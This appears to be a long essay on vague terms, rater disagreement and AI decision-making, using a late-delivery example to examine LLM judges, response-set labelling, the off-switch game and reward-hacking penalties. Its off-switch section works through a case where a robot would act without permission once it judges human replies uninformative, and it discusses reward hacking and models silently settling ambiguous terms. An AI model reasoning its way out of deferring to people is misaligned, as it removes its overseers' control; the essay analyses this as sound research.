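If all the raters thought the delay was acceptable, half of them would have to carelessly press the wrong button to produce an even split. Fewer mistakes are enough if the raters already disagree and most of the mistakes favor the less popular answer. For example, if 60 of 100 raters think the delay was unacceptable, but the form comes with "acceptable" already ticked, the split becomes even when ten of those 60 forget to change it.

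*Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (Gârbacea, 2026) argues that disagreement often reflects real differences between people, and that a reward model trained on everyone's answers can't distinguish full agreement from an even split. The second claim is too strong for a Bradley–Terry model, which gives those two cases different score gaps but can't distinguish one kind of even split from another.

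The company could learn more by changing how it asks. The table gives the results we would expect if only one of the four explanations were true.

| | Ask the same person again | Add information about the delivery | Make the question clearer | Allow more than one answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careless answers | some answers change | still some mistakes | still some mistakes | few choose both |
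| Two firm camps | same answer | same answer, unless the camps disagreed about the facts | same answer | few choose both |
| Different readings | same answer | raters start to agree | raters start to agree | few choose both, unless they notice the other reading |
| Shared borderline case | some answers change | still torn | still torn, unless the company lays down a rule | most choose both |

### Asking the same people again

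Suppose 80 of the 100 raters give the same answer a week later. This could be because 40 of them are torn and choose at random each time, so about half of those 40 switch, or because all 100 have firm views but press the wrong button about 11% of the time. Two ratings from each person can't distinguish these explanations, but ten could. A torn rater would split about five to five, while a careless one would give the same answer about nine times.

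A rater who answers consistently may still regard the 20-minute delay as borderline. She may remember what she said last week, or she may have made up her mind, as Alpha does in Williams's account of choosing under indeterminacy. If she decides once to call the delay acceptable and sticks to it, her ratings will match those of someone who was sure from the start.

Repeated answers are harder to interpret when the rater is a language model. *Rating Roulette* (Haldar and Hockenmaier, 2025) found that models used as judges score the same text inconsistently from one run to the next. These models usually choose words with some randomness, so the changes may come from that randomness rather than from anything unclear in the text.

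### More information and clearer instructions

Extra facts help when raters have been guessing about them. If the company says that the delivery was hot soup, raters who imagined a wardrobe may change their answers. But the added detail also changes the question, since raters may agree that 20 minutes is too late for soup without agreeing about late deliveries in general. And if they already know everything relevant about the soup, an epistemicist and a supervaluationist will both expect them to remain undecided.

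Clearer instructions have a similar problem. If the company tells raters to accept any delay of up to 20 minutes, they will agree almost perfectly, but only because the company has supplied a cut-off. Their agreement isn't evidence that the word "acceptable" already had one.

*Not Self-Decidable* (Rhodes, 2026) gives an example with language models. Four models (two versions of Claude, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1) read single conditions taken from rules and had to decide whether a fixed procedure could check each one or whether it needed judgement. For example, a few lines of code can check that a company keeps its logs for two years, but deciding whether a disclosure is "adequate" needs judgement. The study covered 832 conditions and about 22,000 answers.

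Rhodes measured agreement with kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. Kappa between pairs of models was 0.92 to 0.99 on easy cases, but only 0.20 to 0.50 on conditions from the EU's AI Act and from guidance by FINRA, which regulates American brokers. Much more detailed instructions, with a decision procedure and worked examples, raised it to between 0.55 and 0.69. But Rhodes reports an accuracy of 57.7% with the procedure and 88.8% without it. According to Rhodes, more specific diagnostic criteria in psychiatry similarly increased agreement without increasing validity.

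### Does confident contradiction rule out vagueness?

Rhodes concludes that the models' disagreement on regulatory text is a defect, not a reasonable response to unclear cases. Rhodes argues that if the conditions were ambiguous, the models would all hedge, their uncertainty would be spread evenly over the conditions, and their answers would stay the same when a condition was reworded. Instead, the models contradicted one another, mostly in the middle range between the obvious cases. When Rhodes reworded conditions without changing their meaning, Claude Opus changed 33% of its answers on the contested conditions and 5% on the controls, and GPT-4o changed 44% and 7%.

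This experiment couldn't distinguish models that were all unsure from models that confidently disagreed, though the two cases are different. The instructions allowed no hedging, and the models ran at a setting that removes most of the randomness from their answers. Four unsure models would have had to give firm labels, just as the 100 raters did on their yes-or-no form.

The other two signs fit vagueness quite well. If a category is vague, we should expect people to disagree about borderline cases and agree elsewhere. We should also expect their answers about borderline cases to be unstable, since small influences can change the answer of someone who is undecided.

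In Rhodes's figures, GPT-4o classified 41 of the 231 conditions from regulatory text as checkable, and Llama classified 145. All but 2 of GPT-4o's 41 were also among Llama's 145. If the two models' classifications had been independent, about 15 of the 41 would have fallen outside Llama's set. So the models seem to have ranked the conditions in much the same order but drawn the line in different places, as two people might agree about who is taller than whom but not about who is tall. On 73 rules for a working AI agent, Llama classified fewer as checkable than GPT-4o did, 48 compared with 62, and all but one of Llama's 48 were also among GPT-4o's.

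Two precisifications of "checkable" would give us two nested sets, but so would a single correct line that at least one model had put in the wrong place. Rhodes takes the second view, but language models assigned most of the reference answers for the real rules. A person sorted 53 of the FINRA rules without seeing the models' answers, and agreement was again low, with kappa between 0.34 and 0.48. One person's sorting can't show whether a second person would have drawn the same line.

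The study also shows why agreement doesn't prove that a case is clear. When all four models classified a condition from regulatory text as checkable, they matched the reference answer 97% of the time. For the agent's rules, the figure was only 83%, because the models tended to make the same mistakes.

### Letting raters give more than one answer

The most direct way to find out whether raters are torn is to let them say so. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) compares two ways of asking. A forced choice requires the rater to pick one answer, while a response set lets her pick every answer she considers reasonable, even both "acceptable" and "unacceptable".

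For a question with two answers, the results of a forced choice depend on three things:

share who choose "acceptable" = A + f × B

Here A is the share of raters who think that only "acceptable" is reasonable, B is the share who think both answers are, and f is the chance that someone in the second group picks "acceptable" when she has to choose. Very different groups of raters can give the same total:

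| Only "acceptable" is reasonable | Only "unacceptable" is reasonable | Both are reasonable | Chance of picking "acceptable" if both are | Result of the forced choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 0% | does not matter | 50% |
| 0% | 0% | 100% | 50% | 50% |
| 10% | 40% | 50% | 80% | 50% |

In the last group, four times as many raters firmly reject the delay as firmly accept it. The forced choice hides this because undecided raters tend to choose "acceptable", perhaps to be kind to the courier.

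Guerdan and colleagues add carelessness to this picture. They start from each rater's stable response set, meaning the answers she would consistently accept if she were paying attention. Two tables of probabilities then turn these sets into forced answers:

forced answers = F × E × stable response sets

E gives the chance that a rater with one stable response set mistakenly reports a different one. F gives the chance that she picks each answer from the set she reports. The model uses the same E and F for every rater, which simplifies the mathematics but is surely not quite accurate, since some people are more careless or more forgiving than others.

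They prove that when raters may find more than one answer reasonable, we can't work out the response sets from forced choices alone, even if nobody makes mistakes. The formula for the courier shows why, since it has one known total and several unknown quantities. Adding a "maybe" option solves this if the instructions tell raters to use it whenever they find both answers reasonable. A single choice then gives the same information as a response set.

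In the simulations, one rating per item with the extra option was as useful for choosing between AI judges as three ratings without it. Differences in how people and AI judges choose when both answers seem reasonable distorted this choice more than careless mistakes did, even when raters made mistakes 30% of the time. Careless mistakes affect all the judges' scores in much the same way, so they rarely change which judge comes first.

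But a rater may tick both boxes without thinking the case is borderline. Guerdan and colleagues call a rating task indeterminate whenever the instructions don't single out one correct answer, whether because context is missing or because the words are vague. A rater might tick both because nobody told her whether the parcel contained soup. She might also be sure of her own view but think the other camp's answer is reasonable. And an epistemicist could tick both for a 20-minute delay while believing that exactly one answer is true, because either answer is reasonable when nobody can know which is true.

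### The cost of choosing a judge by forced choices

Guerdan and colleagues studied how much this matters for developers who use language models as judges to rate other AI systems' outputs. Developers normally test a judge by collecting forced choices from people, treating the most common answer as correct, and counting how often the judge matches it.

They tried this on a public collection of online comments that people had rated for toxicity. The public data don't distinguish raters who answered "not toxic" from those who answered "hard to say", so nobody knew how many people in this combined group might also have accepted "toxic". The researchers therefore tried several assumptions:

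share who would accept "toxic" = share who chose it + β × share who didn't

β is the assumed chance that someone who didn't choose "toxic" would still have found it reasonable. They counted a comment as toxic if at least half of the raters would accept that label. Suppose 30% of raters chose "toxic". If β is 0, the comment isn't toxic. If β is 0.3, the share who would accept the label is 0.3 + (0.3 × 0.7), or 51%, and the comment is toxic, though no rater has changed an answer.

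The usual test always picked Claude 3.5 Sonnet from the five models compared. The table shows how often Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Mistral Small would have made the same decision as the raters.

| Assumed β | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Mistral Small |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 61% | 6% |
| 0.1 | 66% | 26% |
| 0.2 | 68% | 52% |
| 0.3 | 55% | 84% |
| 0.4 | 42% | 100% |

Mistral Small looks like the worst judge at the top of the table, where it scores 6%, and a perfect one at the bottom, where it scores 100%. A higher β can only move comments from "not toxic" to "toxic", so for its score to rise that much, Mistral Small must have counted at least 94% of the comments as toxic. Its perfect score is therefore not good evidence that it understood toxicity better than Sonnet. The table shows that the forced choices gave the developers no way to find out which judge to use.

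The researchers later extended the work to 11 rating tasks and 9 commercial models in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (2025). In the worst case they found, the usual method picked judges that performed 31% worse than those picked with response sets. They still had to reconstruct people's response sets from forced choices and an assumed β. A developer could instead measure β by asking some raters for both a forced choice and a response set. In the researchers' experiments, about 200 such pairs were enough for good results.

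The models were asked both to make a forced choice and to mark every answer they would allow, and their own values of β varied across models and tasks. So two judges that agree in a forced choice may differ a lot in which other answers they would allow.

### Ties and hesitation scores

When raters compare two answers, developers sometimes let them declare a tie. A tie can mean that the answers are equally good, that the rater can't tell which is better, or that neither is better and they aren't equal either. The small-improvement argument suggests a test. After a rater declares a tie, the developer can correct a spelling mistake in one answer and ask again. If the rater thought the answers were exactly equal, she should now prefer the corrected one. If she still declares a tie, she probably didn't mean that the answers were equally good, unless she didn't notice the correction or didn't care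 about it.

Du (2025), in *Intuitionistic Fuzzy Sets for Large Language Model Data Annotation*, proposes a more detailed form. The rater uses one slider for how much she supports an answer and another for how much she opposes it. The two can't add up to more than 1, and the remainder is her hesitation:

hesitation = 1 − support − opposition

Rating support and opposition separately distinguishes states of mind that would look alike on a single slider. In Du's examples, a neutral rater gives 0.4 for support and 0.4 for opposition, which leaves a hesitation of 0.2. An uncertain rater gives 0.3 for support and 0.2 for opposition, which leaves a hesitation of 0.5.

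The two sliders can also represent some of the philosophers' rules for belief in borderline cases. On Smith's rule, someone certain that a delay is half acceptable should set both sliders to 0.5, for a hesitation of 0. On Field's, someone certain that there is no fact of the matter should set both to 0, for a hesitation of 1. But someone who has lost the delivery log might also report a hesitation of 1. Under Du's guidelines, high hesitation means that raters are unsure about the quality of an answer, so the score can't distinguish not knowing the answer's quality from there being no fact to know.

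Du reports that raters who used the sliders agreed more than raters who made a simple choice, with average scores of 0.79 and 0.67. They were also more consistent when they repeated some ratings a week later, at 0.84 against 0.73. Each group had only five raters, however, and the comparison of agreement between raters isn't fair. Du's formula for slider agreement would give a score of 0.65 to two people with firmly opposite views (0.8 for support and 0.1 for opposition, and the reverse), who would count as disagreeing if they made a simple choice.

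### Who gets the kidney?

People also hesitate over serious questions. *Who Gets the Kidney?* (Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026) compared people with nine language models from 2024 and 2025 on imaginary cases in which two patients need the same kidney. The patients differed in age, drinking habits and number of dependants. The researchers ran each model 60 times on 14 cases from an earlier study of human choices.

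When they had to choose a patient, people went against the majority about 17% of the time. For the models whose figures the paper gives, the rate was between 0.2% and 6%. These rates aren't fully comparable, because the human answers come from many people, while each model's answers come from asking the same model many times. Dickerson and colleagues reply that developers do use a single model repeatedly, so the spread of its answers matters.

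The more relevant result came when they added the option of tossing a coin. People chose it fairly often, but the models hardly ever did. Claude 3.5 Haiku used it more than the others, though still much less than people. The researchers then tried four other wordings:

- Both patients deserve the kidney.
- Neither patient deserves the kidney.
- Both patients are too similar.
- I need more information.

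The models rarely chose any of these either, although the wording somewhat affected the answers of Claude 3.5 Haiku and Gemini 2.0 Flash. So a model's firm answer is poor evidence that a case is clear, since the model may answer just as firmly where people are torn.

It is less obvious what people meant by tossing a coin. They might have found it indeterminate who should get the kidney, or thought there was an answer they couldn't work out. They might also have been certain that a lottery was the fairest method, or have wanted to avoid responsibility for a death. People tossed coins at similar rates across the 14 cases, though in nine of them the patients differed in only one respect. If people tossed coins mainly because a case was borderline, we would expect more tosses in the hard cases than in the easy ones. The similar rates suggest that some people just preferred a lottery.

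The researchers also trained four smaller models on decisions by 132 people. Before training, these models never tossed a coin. Afterwards they often did, but more than 60% of their coin tosses were in cases where the person had picked a patient, and they didn't toss a coin in more than 75% of the cases where the person had. Dickerson and colleagues conclude that training makes models more indecisive without teaching them *when* to be indecisive.

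These figures may understate what the models learned, because the models saw descriptions of the patients but not of the person deciding. Suppose a quarter of people toss a coin in every case. A model that had learned this perfectly, and tossed a coin a quarter of the time, would still miss three-quarters of the cases where the person tossed one, and would mostly toss a coin where the person had made a choice. A simple decision tree predicted people's answers about as well as the best trained language model (64% accuracy against 66%), so the descriptions may not have contained enough information to do much better.

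### What psychologists have found about borderline cases

Psychologists have tested ordinary vague words in similar ways. In *On the Psychology of Vague Predicates*, Bonini, Osherson and colleagues (1999) asked some Italian speakers for the smallest height at which it is true to call a man tall, and others for the greatest height at which it is false. The average answer to the first question was clearly higher than the average answer to the second, and they found similar gaps for other vague words.

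The researchers, who included Timothy Williamson, suggested that people treat "tall" as having an exact boundary and are unsure where it is. The more obvious explanation is that people think "he is tall" is neither true nor false of the men in the gap. On the researchers' account, if people would rather stay silent than say something false, they will name a height safely above the boundary when asked what is tall, and one safely below it when asked what isn't. Similar gaps appeared for boundaries that are certainly exact but that most people don't know, such as the average height of a group.

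This fits the way a cautious dispatcher might talk. Asked for a delay that is definitely acceptable and one that is definitely not, he might say 15 minutes and 25 minutes. He could give these answers whether he believed in a hidden cut-off or in a range of permissible cut-offs that he wanted to stay outside. Serchuk, Hargreaves and Zach (2011), in *Vagueness, Logic and Use*, also criticised the method of the Italian experiments, and their revised versions of the experiments did not give the same results.

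Bonini and colleagues' hypothesis is about what people assume when they use the word "tall". Those assumptions can be wrong, so "tall" might not have an exact boundary even if the hypothesis is right.

Later experiments seem to point the other way, because many people accept statements about borderline cases that sound like contradictions. Alxatib and Pelletier (2011), in *The Psychology of Vagueness*, showed people a picture of five men of different heights. For the man in the middle, who was 5 feet 11, about 45% said it was true that he was "tall and not tall", and about 54% said it was true that he was "neither tall nor not tall". Ripley (2011), in *Contradictions at the Borders*, showed people circles and squares at various distances and asked how far they agreed that a circle "is near the square and it isn't near the square". Agreement was highest at the middle distances, where it averaged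 about 4 on a scale from 1 to 7. (An average of 4 could itself come from people who all half agreed or from people who agreed and disagreed completely.)

An epistemicist thinks the contradiction is false, and so does a supervaluationist, because no way of making "tall" exact would make the man both tall and not tall. Fuzzy logic seems to do better because it makes the contradiction half true, but by its minimum rule, anyone who accepts the whole statement should accept both parts. Only about 25% of Alxatib and Pelletier's participants said it was true that the man was "not tall", so at least 20% accepted that he was "tall and not tall" without accepting that he was "not tall".

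One explanation is that people interpret words strictly when they can. They hear "he is not tall" as "he is clearly not tall" and reject it. But "he is tall and not tall" could never be true in the strict sense, so they look for a looser reading, such as "he is tall in a way and not tall in a way". Supporters of almost any theory can adopt this explanation. The epistemicist can say that people use the contradiction to report that they can't decide, and the supervaluationist can say they mean that "tall" can be made precise so that it applies to him or so that it doesn't.

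These experiments limit what theorists of vagueness can plausibly claim. A degree theorist who predicts people's answers directly from the minimum rule is wrong about a fifth of Alxatib and Pelletier's participants, and an epistemicist who says that people find borderline contradictions false is wrong about nearly half. But both can keep their theories by changing their account of how people get from what they believe to what they say.

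Better experiments might show that some of these accounts are wrong too, but it is harder to see how they could show whether there is a cut-off. Suppose the company had a perfect record of what every customer would say about every possible delay, however it asked. An epistemicist and a supervaluationist could both accept the whole record, but they would still disagree about whether the customers' use of the word picks out one exact second.

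## What follows if a missing boundary is treated as Bayesian uncertainty?

The delivery company's routing system can send an order by one of two routes. The safe route delivers it on time, which the company scores at 0. The cheap route delivers it 20 minutes late, which scores +10 if that delay is acceptable and −20 if it isn't. If the system has a credence of 0.5 that the delay is acceptable, the cheap route has an expected score of (0.5 × 10) − (0.5 × 20) = −5, so the system should take the safe route.

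So far it makes no difference whether "acceptable" has a hidden cut-off, because a degree theorist would get the same −5 by weighting each score by a degree of truth. The two views give different results when the system can ask somebody before it chooses. If that person knows the answer, the system can take the cheap route after a yes and the safe route after a no, for an expected score of (0.5 × 10) + (0.5 × 0) = 5. It should therefore accept a loss of up to 5 in order to ask.

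Epistemicists think that a borderline case has an answer but that nobody knows it, so they wouldn't use resources to ask people for it. A system that does so also assumes that people can supply the answer.

If the question has no correct answer, a person who has to reply can only pick yes or no. Suppose she is equally likely to pick either, and her reply doesn't change how acceptable the delay is. Then the system takes a route worth −5 half the time and one worth 0 the other half, for an average of −2.5. It would have done better to take the safe route without asking.

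### When a decision is worth asking for

A reply is worth much more if it changes the situation. Suppose the system asks the customer before the courier leaves. If she agrees to wait the extra 20 minutes, her agreement makes the delay acceptable, and the cheap route scores +10. If she objects, the safe route scores 0. The question is worth 5 again, although she had no hidden fact to report. A manager who sets the company's policy can settle the matter in a similar way, but a colleague without that authority can't.

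The customer's agreement only settles questions that are hers to decide. She can agree to cold soup, but she can't make it acceptable for the courier to put pedestrians at risk by taking a faster road.

Asking for a decision is also useful because one ruling can cover many orders, so the system doesn't have to ask about each one and couriers can plan. When asked, the customer may mention something the system didn't know, such as that her guests arrive at seven.

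It will usually be uncertain whether a question has an answer. Suppose the system assigns a probability of 0.7 to there being an answer that the person knows, and 0.3 to there being none, in which case her reply is a coin toss. If a delay with no answer still scores −5 on average, the expected value of asking is (0.7 × 5) − (0.3 × 2.5) = 2.75. With these figures, asking has positive expected value whenever the probability of a known answer is above one third.

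### Active learning

In active learning, a program chooses which cases people label next, usually the ones whose predicted labels are most uncertain. This saves a lot of work when each label reduces the uncertainty.

On the company's scores, an answer is most valuable for a delay of 16 minutes 40 seconds. The credence there is 2/3, both routes have an expected score of 0, and the system should ask if doing so lowers its score by no more than about 6.7 points. If each question lowered the score by 2 points, the system would ask about every delay between 12 and 26 minutes, which is most of the borderline range.

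Suppose the program's model has one exact cut-off and no mistakes in people's answers. The program first asks about 20 minutes and then keeps halving the range, so eleven replies are enough to locate the cut-off to the second. If the rater makes up her mind at the first question and keeps her later answers consistent with it, as in Williams's mind-making, her replies will not look odd. But if her first answer had been no instead of yes, the program would have placed the cut-off on the other side of 20 minutes with the same certainty.

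A program that allows for random variation in the replies has the opposite problem. If it always picks the least predictable case, it will keep asking about one whose replies split evenly, because the next reply is as hard to predict after 1,000 replies as it was at the start.

Disagreement between models can help separate epistemic from aleatoric uncertainty. Suppose every model in a group puts the chance of a yes at 0.5 for soup that is 20 minutes late. For medicine that is 20 minutes late, half of the models put it at 0.1 and half at 0.9. The average is 0.5 in both cases, but the models disagree only about the medicine. A program that selects questions by how much its models disagree will therefore select the one about the medicine rather than the one about the soup, without assuming anything about whether the soup question has an answer.

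Such a program may stop too soon, though. The replies about the soup might also split because half of the raters imagined a customer with a microwave. In that case, a clearer question, or one that let raters give response sets, could provide more information than another thousand forced choices.

### The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, use the value of asking to explain why a robot might let a person switch it off. The robot can act at once, switch itself off, or announce its plan and wait for the person to let it go ahead or switch it off. Acting is worth U to the person, and switching off is worth 0. The robot aims to do what is best for the person but is uncertain about U.

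A rational person lets the robot go ahead when U is positive and stops it when U is negative. Compared with the robot's best alternative, waiting then gains the smaller of these two amounts:

- the chance that U is positive × the average gain when it is
- the chance that U is negative × the average loss when it is

For the cheap route, the two amounts are 0.5 × 10 = 5 and 0.5 × 20 = 10, so waiting gains 5, the same amount the system would give up to get an answer. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues likewise compare their result to the theorem that the expected value of information is never negative.

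The robot benefits from waiting only because the person's choice depends on U. If she let it go ahead with a fixed probability regardless of U, the value of waiting would lie between the values of acting and switching off, so waiting could never beat the better of the two. Her judgment needn't be perfect, however. If she judges correctly with probability q, waiting is worth 15q − 10 for the cheap route, which is positive when q is above 2/3.

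If the delay is a borderline case with no hidden answer, there is no U for the person to know. But the robot's incentive to wait depends only on its own beliefs, so a robot that wrongly assigned a hidden value to every borderline case would still wait. A designer who mainly wants people to stay in control might be happy with that.

But the robot could easily lose this incentive to ask. A capable robot could learn from experience that people's replies about 20-minute delays are no better than coin tosses. With scores of +10 and −20, it would then take the safe route without asking, which is harmless. With scores of +20 and −10, it would go ahead without permission, because acting at once would be worth 5 and waiting for a reply would be worth only 2.5.

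The robot could also misread the person's hesitation. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues model an imperfect person with the formula

P(she lets the robot act) = 1 / (1 + e^(−U/β))

where a larger β means that she makes more mistakes. In this model, mistakes are most likely when little is at stake, and somebody who says yes exactly half the time must be facing a choice where U is 0. People also hesitate over kidneys and abortions, though, and a robot that relied on the formula would conclude that those choices hardly matter.

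Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) prove a related result in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*. A person who has to choose between options she can't compare may choose differently the next time, which makes her look less than fully rational to the robot. The guarantee that the robot will always defer to a rational person then no longer applies, even though she has made no mistake. They conclude that designers should stop assuming that people can rank every pair of options. According to *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025), a robot dealing with an imperfectly rational person will keep its off-switch only if it is uncertain about what she wants. Uncertainty alone doesn't guarantee that the robot will defer.

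*The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) models an AI and a person who may have different information. The AI can always defer to a perfectly rational person who is fully informed, but it never needs to defer when it is fully informed itself. A routing system that knew everything about an order, and how customers had used "acceptable" in the past, might know everything relevant to a borderline delay. If it deferred only because people knew more than it did, it would then have no reason to defer.

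Designers can give the robot a different reason to defer, namely that the decision belongs to the person. In Benavoli and colleagues' model of shutdown, whether the person prefers the robot to shut down depends on the instruction she gives, so telling it to shut down *makes* shutting down the preferred result. No amount of success at the robot's task can outweigh that instruction. This reason for deferring doesn't require the person to know a hidden fact, so it still applies in borderline cases. Benavoli and colleagues admit that such a preference is hard to learn from preference data, so designers would probably have to build it in.

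### Penalties for disputed rewards

Instead of asking, a system can steer away from rewards that look unreliable. Singha (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking*, proposes a way to do this. Reward hacking means getting a high score from a flawed reward without doing what the designers wanted. The method divides each action's estimated value by a number that grows with uncertainty:

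adjusted score = average estimate / (1 + λ × (α × disagreement between models + β × disagreement between raters))

Both kinds of disagreement are measured as standard deviations. λ sets the overall strength of the penalty, and α and β set the weight of each kind. With λ = 2 and α = β = 0.5, which are among the settings Singha used, the divisor is 1 plus the two standard deviations. The table applies this divisor to the courier, assuming the models agree and raters score each delay at either +10 or −20, in the same proportions as the candidate cut-offs.

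| Option | Average score | Disagreement between raters | Adjusted score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15-minute delay | 2.5 | 13 | 0.18 |
| 20-minute delay | −5 | 15 | −0.31 |
| Certain gain of 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Certain loss of 1 | −1 | 0 | −1 |

With the penalty, the system ranks a certain gain of 1 above the disputed 15-minute delay, as one would expect from a cautious rule. But it also ranks the disputed 20-minute delay above a certain loss of 1, although the delay has a much worse average. This happens because dividing a negative number by a larger divisor moves it closer to zero, so the penalty raises negative scores. Singha proves that more uncertainty lowers the adjusted score only for positive averages.

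Adding a constant to make every score positive would avoid this, but the ranking then depends on the constant. With the scores above, the 15-minute delay is slightly better than a safe route worth 0. If we add 20 to every score before applying the penalty, the delay gets 22.5 / 14, or about 1.6, and the safe route gets 20. This is a serious problem for reward models trained on comparisons, because comparisons don't determine where zero is.

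The method worked well in Singha's experiments. In one, a program moved around a grid containing "traps", squares that gave a high reward but were bad by the true objective. Over the last 100 rounds of training, a standard method visited traps about 4,290 times and the new method 274 times. On a smaller grid, the standard method visited traps about 16 times. A penalty for disagreement between raters alone reduced this to 9, a penalty for disagreement between models alone reduced it to 4, and the two together reduced it to about 0.

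The raters in these experiments were three simple programs. One gave steady estimates close to the truth, one gave the traps fairly high scores, and one gave them erratic scores. Singha designed the raters so that disagreement was a sign that the reward was wrong. The theory also assumes that the error in a reward tends to grow with the disagreement about it. If there is no true reward for a 20-minute delay, the raters' disagreement isn't a sign of error.

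More data doesn't remove the penalty either. It can make the models agree, but the raters will still disagree about borderline delays, so the system will keep avoiding them. That may be sensible if the worst outcome is terrible. With late soup, the company permanently gives up some good options because people describe them differently.

### Where the Bayesian model works well enough

A Bayesian can reply that a system doesn't need a correct theory of vagueness to choose a route. A mixture over cut-offs, which assigns a probability to each possible cut-off, may predict people's verdicts well and lead to sensible choices.

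This seems right if the system can't learn anything more before it acts. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that an agent that can't learn about its reward function behaves the same if we replace its distribution over rewards with the average. For the cheap route, the average is −5, whatever the 0.5 stands for.

The reply also works when the scores come from actual events. Suppose the company gains 10 when a customer accepts a late order and loses 20 when she complains. The 0.5 is then only the predicted probability of a complaint, and the company's gain or loss doesn't depend on whether the delay was *really* acceptable.

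Even then, the company should check whether the probability applies to each customer separately or to all of them at once. Suppose it sends 1,000 orders by the cheap route. If half of the customers complain, independently of one another, it will lose about 5,000 and almost certainly between 4,000 and 6,000. If instead one hidden fact decides whether all 1,000 delays are acceptable, it is equally likely to gain 10,000 or lose 20,000. The average is the same, but the company might need a large reserve only in the second case. A single cut-off with an uncertain location is therefore a poor model of customers who differ in which delays they accept.

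The mixture also gives the company an exact rule. The system takes the cheap route for delays of less than 16 minutes 40 seconds and the safe route for longer ones. If an unacceptable delay scored −10 instead of −20, the system would switch at 20 minutes. The switching point depends on the scores as well as on the word, so using the rule doesn't require believing that this point marks the last acceptable second.

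The reply is weaker when the score is meant to measure acceptability itself and the system can collect evidence about acceptability. After the eleven questions, the mixture spans only one second, and the system will treat a rater's decisions as the discovery of a boundary. It will no longer ask about a 20-minute delay or report that the delay is borderline.

A Bayesian could fix this by adding the hypothesis that there is no cut-off. But the system would then need a score for a delay that is neither acceptable nor unacceptable. The earlier calculation used −5, the average of the two scores. A very cautious company might use −20, and one that thinks borderline delays deserve no penalty might use 0. The system cannot learn which score to use from any amount of evidence about customers' verdicts.

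### Other ways to handle the 20-minute case

The table compares the Bayesian approach with four others.

| Approach | Route for the 20-minute case | Would the system ask first? |
|---|---|---|
| Mixture over cut-offs | safe | yes, at a cost of up to 5 |
| Set of reward functions, with Caprice | either | no |
| Abstention | a person chooses, or a default applies | it hands over every borderline case |
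| Written limit of 20 minutes | cheap | no |
| Judgement where rules run out | depends on the context | yes, if the customer's wishes are unclear |

**A set of reward functions** contains one function for each permissible cut-off and no probabilities. The cheap route is better on some functions and the safe route is better on others, so the system has no overall ranking of the two. This fits the small-improvement argument, because making the cheap route slightly cheaper still doesn't make it better on every function. The system still has to ship the order, so it needs a further rule, such as Caprice, which permits any act that is best on at least one function.

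Under Caprice, the system would never pay to ask whether a 20-minute delay is acceptable, because no single function leaves that question open. The delay is certainly acceptable on a function with a cut-off at 25 minutes and certainly unacceptable on one with a cut-off at 15 minutes. The system could still have a reason to pay for ordinary facts. If the cheap route is equally likely to make the order 5 or 20 minutes late, a traffic report would be worth up to 5 on the function with a cut-off at 15 minutes. A set of functions therefore separates questions about the boundary from questions about ordinary facts, which a mixture doesn't do. The drawback is that the system also won't ask the customer for her agreement unless the designers include the effect of that agreement in the scores.

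**Abstention** means that the system marks the case as undecided. This works well if somebody with the authority to decide is ready to take over. Otherwise, a default decides the case. If the default is the safe route, the company treats every borderline delay as unacceptable, including an 11-minute delay for which the cheap route has a value of 8.5 under the mixture. Abstention also replaces one exact line with two, one where abstaining starts and one where it stops.

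**A written rule** could define delays of up to 20 minutes as acceptable. The company then doesn't need to ask what "acceptable" means in each case, and customers know what to expect and can complain about the rule itself. But couriers who used to arrive 12 minutes late may respond by arriving 19 minutes late. The rule will also sometimes give a silly result, such as treating a wardrobe that comes 21 minutes late as worse than soup that comes 19 minutes late and cold.

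Judgement is meant to handle cases that the rules didn't foresee. The Model Spec is OpenAI's public description of how its models should behave. In *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (October 2026), OpenAI writes that models need to understand human intentions and values to "exercise good judgment" where their instructions don't explicitly cover a situation. They should also remain faithful to human intent and oversight. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* that most of the rules are defaults that users and developers can change, with firm limits only where people need protection.

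*OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes at length a passage that bears on the difference between learning an answer and getting a decision. Under it, a model may consider what a user would want after more thought and may raise points she has overlooked, but it shouldn't treat its prediction of what she would eventually decide as a decision she has already made. By this standard, a system that is 95% sure a customer would agree to a 20-minute delay still doesn't have her agreement.

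A routing system built on these principles would check the context first. It might take the cheap route if the item is a wardrobe but ask the customer if it is soup. Mowshowitz describes similar advice for models handling unclear requests, which is to cover every reading if possible and otherwise ask for clarification or offer a safer alternative.

This advice is sensible, but it doesn't help much with a delay that is still borderline when the context is clear and the customer doesn't answer. Mowshowitz complains that many of the Spec's new examples have obvious answers and don't teach the model what to do in hard cases. An earlier document, OpenAI's *our approach to the model spec*, says that the Spec's preamble should help resolve ambiguity about how to apply it. A preamble might settle which considerations matter most, but probably not how many minutes are too many. According to Newsroom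 America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), OpenAI also acknowledges that its models don't fully follow the Spec yet.

### Models that settle open terms silently

Another risk of judgement is that nobody may notice when a model has made a decision. In *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs*, Gur-Arieh, Wang and Fazelpour (2026) call it "ambiguity collapse" when a large language model (LLM) simply picks one of several legitimate interpretations of a term. They use "ambiguity" to include vagueness.

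In 2023, a school district in Iowa used ChatGPT to screen its library catalogue for books that depicted "sex acts", which it had to remove. The Bible is a borderline case, since some of its passages at least allude to sex acts. A yes-or-no answer from the model hides this, along with the details that pointed the other way. Gur-Arieh and colleagues call this the "loss of residuals". They think people often need "a brief map of the gray zone" more than a verdict.

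They describe several other risks. A manager who asks a model for the most "qualified" applicant may get a confident answer that depends on how the model weighs the job's requirements, and may mistake it for an objective assessment. People who leave interpretation to models may lose practice at it. And if researchers treat a model's labels as correct answers in a dataset, later models will learn to draw the line where that model did. In the courier's case, one model's arbitrary verdicts on 20-minute delays could become the next model's training data, and the records might then no longer show that the cases were ever unclear.

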